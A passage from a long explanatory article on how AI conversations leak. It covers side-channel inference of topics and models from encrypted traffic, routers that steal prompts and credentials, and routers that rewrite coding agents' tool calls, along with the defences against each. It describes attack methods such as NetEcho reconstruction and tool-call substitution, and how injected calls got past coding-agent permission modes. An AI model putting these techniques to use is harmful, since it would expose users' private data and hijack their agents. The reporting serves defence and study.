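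If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* conversations is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A test with no false alarms therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 2,343 conversations, this limit is 0.13%. If there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each real target, a rate at this limit would produce about 13 false alarms per target, and a classifier with low recall would still miss most of the targets.

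| Recall | Projected precision | Precision the test can guarantee, *n* = 2,343 | The same, if *n* were 11,716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 100% (eight models) | 3.8% | 16.3% |

The last column is a generous upper limit. McDonald and Bar Or repeated each test five times with different random splits, but all five drew on the same 11,716 questions. To guarantee even 90% precision at 50% recall, they would have needed to test about 540,000 unrelated conversations without a false positive.

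The attack may still be precise, since the data is consistent with a true precision of 100% as well as one of 1.5%. Both publications warn that the figures are projections from limited data. But Microsoft also writes that a government could "reliably identify" people asking about monitored subjects, and the test is far too small to support that claim.

An imprecise attack can still be dangerous, because a police force could use it to decide whom to watch more closely. At 20% recall and the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the data, a flagged conversation has a 1.5% chance of being on the topic, about 150 times the chance for a conversation picked at random. If errors were independent, two flags on the same user at 50% recall would raise the probability from one in 10,000 to about 94%. But errors are probably not independent, because someone whose innocent questions resemble the target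 topic once is likely to ask similar ones again.

The choice of questions also makes the test easier than real surveillance. The target questions are all short, and most ask whether something is against the law, while the background questions range from rainbows to job interviews. A classifier could do well by recognising the typical shape of a short legal answer, but it would then also flag people who ask about tax or parking fines. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *SkillWatermark*. They recorded the traffic from one question about planets and one about black holes, and a plot clearly separated the two. When a language model rephrased the questions in varied styles, the two groups overlapped completely. That experiment was small and used only one pair of topics. McDonald and Bar Or did test on new phrasings, but their 100 versions may vary less than real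 users' questions.

Other conditions favour the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or recorded only single replies, but real conversations often have many turns, which give an attacker more traffic to analyse. Their classifiers for GPT-4o also kept improving as they collected more data.

### Recognising models and agents

The same methods can identify the software behind the traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) present the largest public dataset for this in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each, and computed 168 statistics from each recording of the traffic, such as packet sizes, gaps between packets and the lengths of bursts (runs of packets in one direction).

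The classifier identified the right model out of ten 95.7% of the time in the paper's main analysis, though the abstract gives 97.7%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Using bursts alone, the classifier was right 94.2% of the time. It could also distinguish two models built on the same base model, because further training had changed how one of them answers. With 20 candidate models, it was right 92% of the time.

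Identifying the type of request was harder. A classifier that saw only the reply traffic sorted prompts into six categories, including summarising, coding and mathematics, with 67.4% accuracy (the paper's abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. It often confused coding with mathematics, probably because both produce similar step-by-step answers.

The paper's title refers to cloud services, but the researchers ran open models on their own server. This made the experiment controlled and easy to repeat, but it left out the load balancing and congestion of a commercial service. It may also have made the models easier to recognise. The smallest burst in a reply barely varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Some of the signal may therefore come from fixed data in the server's messages, perhaps even the length of the model's name. The test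 was also "closed-world": every recording came from one of the ten candidates, whereas a real observer would also encounter traffic from models that the classifier was not trained on.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do different kinds of work. A web search causes a pause and then a summary, while an image arrives as a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a system called AgentPrint to exploit this. They wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, recorded the encrypted traffic between the user and the agent, and trained a neural network on it.

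AgentPrint recognised which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the test included unfamiliar agents. AgentPrint also recognised which of five kinds of task an agent was doing 94.1% of the time. Identifying the agent can reveal private information about a user even if the eavesdropper can't read the conversation, since someone who often consults a diagnosis agent may be a doctor or may be ill.

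Zhang, Deng and colleagues went on to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. With 12 groups of occupations to choose from, their system's top three guesses included the right one 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time for simulated users across all jobs. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time. The system achieved 69.1% for 49 real people, but that test relied on their preferences among agents, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on months of their actual traffic.

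Encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of task a team of agents is doing. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents do ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, and trained a classifier to identify the kind of task from the agents' traffic with the model. It was right about 86% of the time when given all the agents' traffic, and 66.5% to 78% of the time when given only one agent's, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy dropped to 52% when they trained the classifier on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another. They recorded the traffic inside the server, before it had crossed any real network.

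*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unauthorised agents on company computers, lists the practical requirements and limits of such an analysis. The observer needs a place to record traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer, which can't be tied to a particular program or user. Companies have easier ways to inspect their own machines, while internet providers and governments don't, but they already have a place to record traffic and can use the same trained classifier for every customer on the network.

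### Padding, batching and injected packets

Defences try to break the link between the text and the pattern of traffic. Padding adds meaningless data to each message, batching holds tokens back to send several together, and packet injection mixes fake messages in with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and the defences helped it unusually little.

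| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears later and in larger jumps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The padding result comes from Microsoft's Azure service with its real defence switched on. The researchers simulated the other two defences by altering recorded traffic. Batching worked much better on most other models they tried, and they conclude that batches of five or more tokens remove most of the risk. The effect of injected packets also varied by model. With packet sizes alone, the score for xAI's Grok 3 mini fell from 90.0% to 72.1%, while the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash did not fall.

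Random padding is a much better defence against Weiss and colleagues' reconstruction, which needs the length of each token, than against a classifier that looks at the whole reply. Suppose a service adds a random 0 to 31 bytes to each token. This hides the length of any single token well, but over a reply of 400 tokens the randomness mostly averages out, and an observer can estimate the average token length to within about half a character. The number of tokens and the time between them also stay visible.

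Microsoft says that padding on Azure reduced the attack to "no longer a practical risk", which is hard to reconcile with the attack's score of 92.9% with padding. The attack scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which had no deliberate defence, and McDonald and Bar Or list that model among those still at substantial risk. The two scores come from slightly different tests, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, either the padding leaves a practical risk or the attack on Claude 3 Haiku never posed much of one, and the base-rate calculation makes the second quite plausible.

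Stronger padding makes every message the same size, so sizes reveal only how many messages there were. Sending these messages at a fixed rate, with dummy messages when there is nothing to send, hides the real timing as well. This is the most complete defence for a streamed reply, but it wastes bandwidth and limits the stream to the chosen rate even when the model could go faster.

Pouryousef and colleagues tried lower-overhead measures that don't change how the service sends data. Wrapping the prompt in extra instructions lowered the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing how random the replies are lowered it to between 75% and 89%. In both cases the classifier had trained on ordinary traffic. An attacker who expected these measures could also train on altered traffic, and would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

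### Who adopted the defences, and where they fail

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to its streamed replies, and Microsoft and Mistral do much the same. Whisper Leak does not name the providers that declined to act or never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than for privacy. Whisper Leak's main results all predate the fixes and concern models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they don't show how exposed those companies' users are today.

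A provider's defences may also not cover the whole path to the user. In 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of building an AI app and found full protection in only one, the web chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, which both batch and pad. Many other companies buy access to a model and build their own chatbot. The provider may pad or batch what it sends to such a company's server, but the server then unpacks the reply and often streams it to the user one token at a time, and popular web frameworks have no built-in padding option. An observer near the user sees only the traffic on this last link, where the provider's padding and batching no longer apply.

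The survey also says that Cloudflare was the only company known to pad replies sent through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. This conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account of OpenAI's fix in August, though the survey may have examined OpenAI's service before the fix.

To measure what still leaks, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to sort medical and legal conversations into ten topics each. They classified 98% of the medical conversations correctly on DeepSeek's own chatbot. Accuracy was 73% on OpenAI's GPT-4o when they watched the API traffic, which carried about two tokens per packet. It rose to 92% when they put an ordinary web chatbot in front of the same kind of model and watched the user's connection.

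The NetEcho attack tries to recover a whole conversation, including the user's prompt, from encrypted traffic. The attacker first uses the same app as an ordinary customer and builds a collection of conversations with their traffic patterns. Given a victim's traffic, NetEcho finds the most similar patterns in the collection and uses a language model to write a reply that fits both those examples and the observed lengths. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker can then send the guess to the app, compare the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeat the process with the closest matches.

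Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that NetEcho recovers about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. But they built the medical prompts from structured records, each one a request to pick the disease on a given list that best matched some symptoms. An attacker who knows the form of the question and has a limited number of diseases to choose from has far less to guess than one facing an open conversation. The result is most worrying for specialised apps that collect information through fixed questionnaires, as many medical services do. It does not show that NetEcho can read arbitrary chats, or that it works against the providers' own padded chatbots, which the researchers did not attack.

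Li and colleagues propose a way around the unpredictability of ordinary conversation. An attacker publishes an agent add-on whose harmless-looking instructions shorten replies or trigger a web search whenever the prompt mentions certain subjects, then watches for those changes in the encrypted traffic. The researchers showed that the changes are visible and that automated security checks approve the add-ons, but they did not measure how much private information an attacker would recover, leaving that for later work.

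Other customers of a service can also exploit timing. If one of their own prompts gets an unusually quick response, they learn that the service has recently processed similar text for someone else. Padding the network traffic does not prevent this, so defences such as *Mirage* (2026) isolate customers' stored results from one another.

Microsoft recommends that users avoid very sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, and choose providers that have added defences. A VPN sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network can no longer easily see which AI service it is going to. But the sizes and timing of the packets are still visible, and the VPN company can also see the destination. Turning streaming off, where a service allows it, protects more, because the reply arrives all at once and an observer learns only its total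 length and how long it took.

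## Routers and resellers that read prompts

Anyone who decrypts a connection can read the conversation, whereas an eavesdropper on the encrypted traffic has to guess at it from packet sizes. The third premise of the argument from encryption is that the user meant to trust every machine that decrypts the messages. The certificate check largely establishes this for someone who connects directly to a provider such as OpenAI. But many developers connect through a router, and two large studies from 2026 found that routers, resellers and intruders were reading prompts and trying out the passwords in them.

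### Why people use routers

One reason is convenience. OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers, offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers through a single interface. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes how OpenRouter sends a request for a particular model to whichever host is cheapest, fastest or best, depending on the customer's settings. OpenRouter processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

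Other customers use routers because the provider doesn't serve their country or limits how much they can use. The security company SOCRadar describes a market in "dark tokens", where resellers use fraudulent or shared accounts to offer unauthorised access to leading models at a fraction of the official price. The market is concentrated in China, where geographic blocks keep many people from buying directly, but it has customers worldwide.

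Setting up a router takes little skill. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, a free program for running one.

### A chain of connections

A router ends the developer's TLS connection and opens a second one, so it holds the whole exchange in plaintext, including both API keys and any password the agent has read from a file. The second connection may lead to another router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of Liu and colleagues' study, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. That reseller buys from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter. OpenRouter then passes the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read everything, but the developer chose only the first and can't see the others.

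### What 428 routers did

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and independent online shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated sandbox, where harmful commands couldn't do real damage. The agent worked on realistic tasks, such as installing packages and editing files, and carried out every command the router returned. The researchers monitored the agent's network connections, files and processes, and had a second agent review anything suspicious. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one an attacker controlled.

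Nine routers, one paid and eight free, did this. Two of the free ones were set up to avoid detection. One started only after 50 requests. The other altered commands only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent was running commands without asking the user ("YOLO mode"). Other routers may have had triggers that the test never set off, so nine is a minimum.

A router that only copies secrets changes nothing that the customer could notice. To detect copying, the researchers planted "canaries", secrets that exist only as bait. They put keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, into the traffic and watched for any use. The keys had no legitimate users, so any activity meant that someone had taken them. This happened with 17 of the free routers. With another free router, someone stole cryptocurrency worth less than $50 from a test wallet whose private key the researchers had planted.

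These numbers are also minimums, because a thief who stores a key and never tries it leaves no trace. The router's operator may not be the thief, since another router further along the chain could have taken the key.

None of the 28 paid routers led to the use of a planted key, but this is weak evidence that paying makes a customer safer. If paid routers leaked keys as often as the free ones did (17 in 400), a sample of 28 would still contain no leaks about 30% of the time.

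The sample also covers only part of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. Liu and colleagues did not test invitation-only routers or those built for large companies. Their results show that buying cheap access from a stranger is risky, but not how often larger services such as OpenRouter or Amazon Bedrock misbehave.

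### Leaked keys and decoy routers

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to see how traffic can reach a stranger even when the customer's own router is honest. In the first, they leaked one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with the key, and their use of it exposed more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key. But a developer whose router runs on stolen keys may expose their work to the keys' owners as well as to the router.

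In the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy routers with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people then routed real customers' traffic through them. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, exposing 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions run by developers who had probably never heard of the decoys.

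In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was in YOLO mode, running commands without asking, so the researchers could have taken over the developers' projects by altering a single reply. They did not do so, and kept only totals and scrambled identifiers. That share is probably not typical of developers in general, because these sessions all came through insecure routers. The company Security Arsenal describes a similar case, in which other people listed a researcher's decoy as a free AI service and it then received a real coding session, including the conversation history and a list of the tools the agent could run.

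Companies can avoid unknown operators by running their own router, but they then have to secure it. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular router program, that could read every request and response on affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A separate flaw, which LiteLLM's developers fixed in August, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of the user's choice.

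### The Dragos canary study

The security company Dragos used canaries on a much larger scale and found leaks at the companies that run the models as well as at routers. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that appeared nowhere else, such as unique web links, passwords and AWS keys for empty accounts, so anyone who used one must have got it from that prompt.

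Dragos found that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, which are companies that run models for other people. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest, the attacker stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the stolen requests had been rejected before reaching a model, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, just after decryption.

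The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and attempted to create new users to keep access. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. This inference is strong because the providers handled the bait and the real requests together.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace for AI services sends requests to the cheapest seller, and some sellers offered low prices, switched on logging and read what came in. They seemed to be individuals working from home. One, in France, found passwords in two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers. The same person tested several AWS keys, including one that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

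Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. These included prompts Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the same models. In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

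Someone who logs in with a stolen password has clearly misused it, but an opened link is weaker evidence because an automatic security scanner might open it without anyone reading the prompt. Large American providers also opened some of the links. However, canaries can't detect a thief who wants the prompts themselves, perhaps for trade secrets or training data, and ignores the links and keys.

### How the companies responded

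OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers from its service and notified all customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (each one provider's version of a particular model) from its zero-data-retention list, some as a precaution. OpenRouter said the research had not found a breach of OpenRouter's own systems. It also said it would start running similar tests itself and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

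OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and Dragos did not name the three that attackers had broken into. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither company has said whether the two groups are the same. Several providers have published their own accounts, which Cornelißen and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarise.

| Company | What it disclosed | Requests affected |
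|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Its AI coding agent published an access token, which someone used to download stored samples of prompts | Mainly four days in June and July 2026, for three models |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests as it processed them | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself, where others may have read or stored them | No dates given |
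| MiniMax | Its security system extracted web links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them | Included requests marked for zero data retention |
| Atlas Cloud | It told users to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed | Requests to MiniMax M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |

Together AI's case was a leak of stored data, not an interception. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five of the researchers' planted credentials. Phala's case is closer to interception, and it is more surprising because Phala sells inference in protected hardware meant to hide prompts even from the operator.

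The account from MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, closely resembles Dragos's description of an unnamed lab, though this does not prove that they are the same. MiniMax says it has switched off the link-opening system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties, apart from the opened links. A security scanner could account for the opened links in Dragos's study, but not for the one that someone posted on Feishu weeks later.

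### What retention settings and contracts can enforce

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. Some of the prompts that attackers stole carried a ZDR flag, as did some of those whose links the Chinese lab opened. The lab's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked either ZDR or "no data collection", a higher share than the "more than half" for all prompts. There is no sign that the flags helped, but the higher share doesn't show that they made things worse, since the two groups may have taken different routes.

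Rašić concludes that the flag is "sort of a wish", and that the leaks were the system working as designed, not a security breach. That is fair for a provider that ignored the flag, but wrong for the three that attackers broke into. As Moore put it, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Even if a provider deletes every prompt as soon as it has answered, an intruder can copy them all as they arrive.

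Even against leaks of stored data, ZDR helps only if the provider keeps its promise. Together AI made ZDR the default for new accounts after its own leak, but customers can't easily tell whether a provider is complying. A canary can prove that someone kept a prompt, but not that everyone deleted it.

A router can use the flag to decide where to send a request. OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to endpoints on its zero data retention (ZDR) list. They can separately exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Opting out of training is weaker, because it still permits providers that keep prompts for other reasons. All these settings rely on what providers say about themselves, and a provider may pass the request on to a company that hasn't made the same commitments.

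Contracts have the same gap, because a customer can hold a router to its own terms but usually has no contract with the model providers behind it, and may not know who they are. OpenRouter's terms include a *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), but in a copy of its privacy policy archived by ConductAtlas, the company says that it neither controls nor takes responsibility for how models handle customers' inputs, and refers customers to the providers' terms. Even a good contract mostly helps after a leak is discovered, when the customer can claim compensation or leave.

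The law may not protect users either. China, for example, bars generative AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify users, but the rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It may not protect an American customer whose prompt reaches a Chinese lab through a router.

Dragos recommends choosing hosts by name instead of accepting a router's default, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model exposes the prompt to the fewest parties, though that company can still suffer a breach or share data with others.

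### Readers with permission

It is debatable whether a router that the user chose is an interceptor. It is an intended recipient in the sense that the user sent it the message and knew, or could have known, that it had to decrypt the message to pass it on. But permission to read something for one purpose doesn't cover every other purpose. A translator has to read a client's letter, but has no right to use the bank details in it. By the same reasoning, a router may read a request to forward it and bill for it, but is intercepting if it tries out the passwords in the request or changes the reply.

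Companies further along the chain are harder to classify. The marketplace sellers in Dragos's study had valid connections and received the prompts from a party entitled to send them. But customers of the router that secretly forwarded its traffic had never agreed to this, so for them the sellers were interceptors. Ordinary subcontracting is different if the user's agreement allows it, even if few users read the details. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports a breach at a company that many users of Notion, a note-taking app, had probably never heard of. Whether a company is an interceptor or a permitted subcontractor affects who is to blame, but it doesn't change what the company can technically read.

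Employers can also read their staff's AI traffic, even if the staff did not choose to have it inspected. To inspect encrypted traffic, a company installs its own certificate authority on its computers and sends their connections through an inspection server. When an employee opens a chatbot's website, this server creates a certificate for that site, and the browser accepts the certificate because it trusts the company's authority. The server decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again for the real site. The technique is the same as in a man-in-the-middle attack, which certificates are meant to prevent, but here the computer's owner has set it up.

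Companies have good reasons to want prompts inspected. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note that employees routinely expose sensitive documents by uploading them to AI services, and that malware also uses these services to analyse stolen files. As an alternative, they propose planting realistic documents with hidden identifiers, so that uploads can be recognised when they reach the AI service.

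Whether inspection counts as interception depends on whose consent matters. The company owns the computer and often the documents, so it has a strong claim to check what leaves its network. But an employee may ask a chatbot about an illness or a dispute with a manager, believing that only the AI provider can read the conversation. Inspection is much easier to defend if the company tells staff about it, though employees who need the job may have little choice but to agree. If the company doesn't tell them, it is intercepting their conversations in the ordinary sense of the word, even where the law allows it. An employee can often detect inspection by looking at the site's certificate, which will name the company or its security supplier as the issuer.

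Inspection also creates a new target for attackers. Anyone who breaks into the inspection server can read the whole workforce's traffic, and anyone who steals the private key of the company's certificate authority can impersonate almost any website to the company's computers. The employee's browser can also no longer check the real site's certificate, so if the inspection server checks it poorly, an outside attacker can get between the company and the AI provider without triggering a browser warning.

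## Altered replies: how a middleman can change what an agent does

The fourth premise of the argument from encryption is that messages arrive as their senders wrote them. TLS ensures this when a developer connects directly to a provider, because altering a reply on the network breaks the connection. But a router decrypts the provider's reply and can encrypt a different one for the customer without breaking the connection. Liu and colleagues caught nine of 428 routers injecting malicious code this way. The harm depends on which part of the reply the router changes.

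### One changed field

The developer reads a reply's prose, but the agent's software ignores the prose and executes the tool calls. Suppose a developer asks what a project does, and the model decides to read the project's README file. A router could change one field of the reply:

| Part of the reply | What the model wrote | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | I'll read the README first. | I'll read the README first. |
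| Tool | shell | shell |
| Command | `cat README.md` | `cat LICENSE` |

Both commands are harmless, and the second only prints the project's licence. The agent runs the second command because it is in the right format, even though the sentence shown to the developer describes something else. A router could just as easily substitute a command that deletes files. When the agent sends the conversation back with its next request, the altered command appears as the model's own output, unless the router restores the original.

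Luo and colleagues describe other fields that a router can change. It can swap one tool for another or add a tool call to a reply in which the model refused to act. It can also make the agent repeat a step by changing the "finish reason", which records why the model stopped. Luo and colleagues examined 25 popular agents and found that 23 can be set up to use a router because they accept a user's own key or a custom address.

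### Why safety training, TLS and text filters miss the change

Safety training can't prevent a router from changing a reply after the model has written it. TLS doesn't reveal the change either. The router is the sender on the connection to the developer, so the altered reply arrives with a valid certificate and intact integrity tags.

Text filters that look for suspicious content can miss an altered reply because it can look ordinary. In Luo and colleagues' attack, the router sends the altered draft back to the same model, using the customer's own key, and asks it to rewrite the surrounding prose to match, so the result is in the model's usual style. A statistical test that compares replies with genuine samples from the model flagged 54.2% of the runs altered this way. Filters aimed at the altered code did worse. The best one, which looks for improbable text, caught 30% of altered programming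 exercises and 9% of altered fixes to real software at a 5% false-alarm rate. But the rewriting roughly doubles the tokens used on the affected turns, which a customer who watches usage closely might notice.

Prompt injection can lead to the same harmful command, but the model's training may lead it to refuse, and a filter can examine the hostile text before the model reads it. A successful injection also leaves the harmful command in the provider's copy of the reply, whereas a command inserted by a router appears only in the agent's copy, so comparing the two copies would expose the change.

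### What Luo and colleagues measured

In *Rewriting the Response Path* (May 2026), Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer would notice altered replies. They ran their own copy of a popular router program and had it rewrite replies from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Their most realistic test used real bugs in Django, a program for building websites, from the SWE-bench collection of software bugs. For each bug, the model wrote a fix and the router inserted a security weakness into it. The researchers then ran the project's public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security check. The router could reliably make such a change for 12 of the 18 bugs, which gave 60 runs across the five models.

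The altered code failed the hidden security check in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% when the router changed nothing. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that this happens "with public tests still passing", but only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed those tests. Between 20.7% and 51.7% of the altered fixes therefore passed the public tests but failed the security check, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The router did not cause most of the public test failures, because many unaltered fixes failed those tests too.

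The researchers repeated the experiment on 500 tasks from APPS, a set of programming exercises. The altered solutions passed the public tests in 62.4% of tasks, and 99.7% of those failed the hidden check. So in about 62% of all tasks, the developer would see weakened code pass the tests. This is better evidence that tests can miss the change than the Django result, although the exercises are simpler than real projects.

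The third test, Agent Security Bench (ASB), covers agents in ten roles, none of which involves coding. Rewriting the reply made the agent take the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks, while injecting instructions directly into the prompt succeeded in 42.6%.

| Test | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Django bugs in SWE-bench | 69.0% | Runs that failed the hidden security check, whether or not they passed the public tests |
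| APPS | 99.7% | Solutions that failed the hidden check, out of those that passed the public tests |
| ASB | 89.1% | Tasks in which the agent took the attacker's action |

Luo and colleagues call the ASB comparison "not like-for-like", because prompt injection, unlike a rewritten reply, has to persuade the model. The comparison shows that defences against prompt injection don't cover altered replies, but it doesn't show that a router is twice as dangerous as a hostile web page. The success rate still varied by model, from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5.

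A router can also alter the request. This succeeded in 98.9% of ASB tasks and 55.6% of Django runs, but in none of the APPS tasks, so altering requests is not always more or less dangerous than altering replies.

In one demonstration with Anthropic's Claude Code, the model wrote a fix in which Django neutralises untrusted text before showing it on a web page. The router changed one function name so that Django would treat the text as safe, which lets an attacker plant a script in the page. The project's unit tests all passed because they did not check for this weakness, and Claude Code reported that it had verified the fix.

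### How often routers alter traffic

These experiments show what a router can do, but they are little evidence of how most routers behave. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and setup questions and found no confirmed cases of injected code.

This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding. If 2.1% of routers inject code, as in the earlier sample, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only single questions, so they could have missed a router that waits for a long agent session or a password.

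They did find four routers that returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. The researchers did not run these calls, and the problem had disappeared when they tested again 11 to 18 days later. A router that loses the setting while converting a request between formats would produce the same result as a malicious one. The developer can prevent any harm by having the agent's software reject tool calls that the request didn't allow.

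Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. They may have added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the count, but the study's tests could not distinguish between these explanations. The answers also differed noticeably from the official model's at seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the other ten. Those routers may have substituted a weaker model, but changed settings or stored answers could have the same effect.

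### Checks on the developer's machine

A developer can check tool calls before the agent runs them, without help from the provider. Coding agents already have some controls of this kind. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested them by injecting 400 malicious tool calls into three coding tasks through a router the researchers controlled. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls in any mode tested.

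Some of those modes should have been safer. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the injected call didn't come from the model. Other modes ask a model to review each action, but the review request also goes through the router, which can tamper with it. The researchers left out the mode in which Claude Code repeatedly asks the developer for approval, so the 0% result doesn't cover developers who read every command. They might well spot a strange command, but a small change in a long file edit is much harder to see.

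The researchers then tried two extra checks on Claude Code. An allowlist, which permits only approved web domains and software packages, stopped 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had disguised them. A separate reviewing model, reached by a direct connection, stopped 39.1% to 64.4%. Both checks also blocked some legitimate calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls that the reviewing models stopped were harmless.

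Liu and colleagues got much better results from a similar allowlist, which they call a policy gate. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, it blocked every injected sample and raised false alarms on 1.0% of harmless calls. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. A quarter of the 400 malicious calls in the other study inserted faulty code, which doesn't have to mention a forbidden domain or package. But Liu and colleagues' gate failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked. Their second check, which flags tool calls that look unusual, caught 89.0% of plain injections.

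The third check that Liu and colleagues tested is an append-only log, a record of requests and replies that nobody can edit later without being detected. A log can't stop a harmful command, but the developer can use it after an incident to find out which sessions the router altered, especially if the provider has kept its own copy of the traffic. The provider may have no copy for customers who chose zero data retention.

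All these checks test whether a tool call looks acceptable, not whether the model wrote it. According to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*, Liu and colleagues concluded that customers can't fully prove where a tool call came from without the provider's help.

### Signing the tool calls

The provider can help by adding a digital signature, which it makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A router without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered reply. Email uses a similar method to show that a message came from the domain it names, even if it passed through other companies' servers.

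Luo and colleagues' version, sign-c, adds two programs. A gateway sits in front of the model and a "shim" runs next to the agent, with the router between them. They handle each exchange as follows:

1. The shim signs the request and sends it through the router. The gateway checks this signature before passing the request to the model.
2. When the model replies, the gateway extracts the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason.
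3. The gateway puts these parts into a standard format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes.
4. It signs the fingerprint together with one of the request and the numbers of the session and turn.
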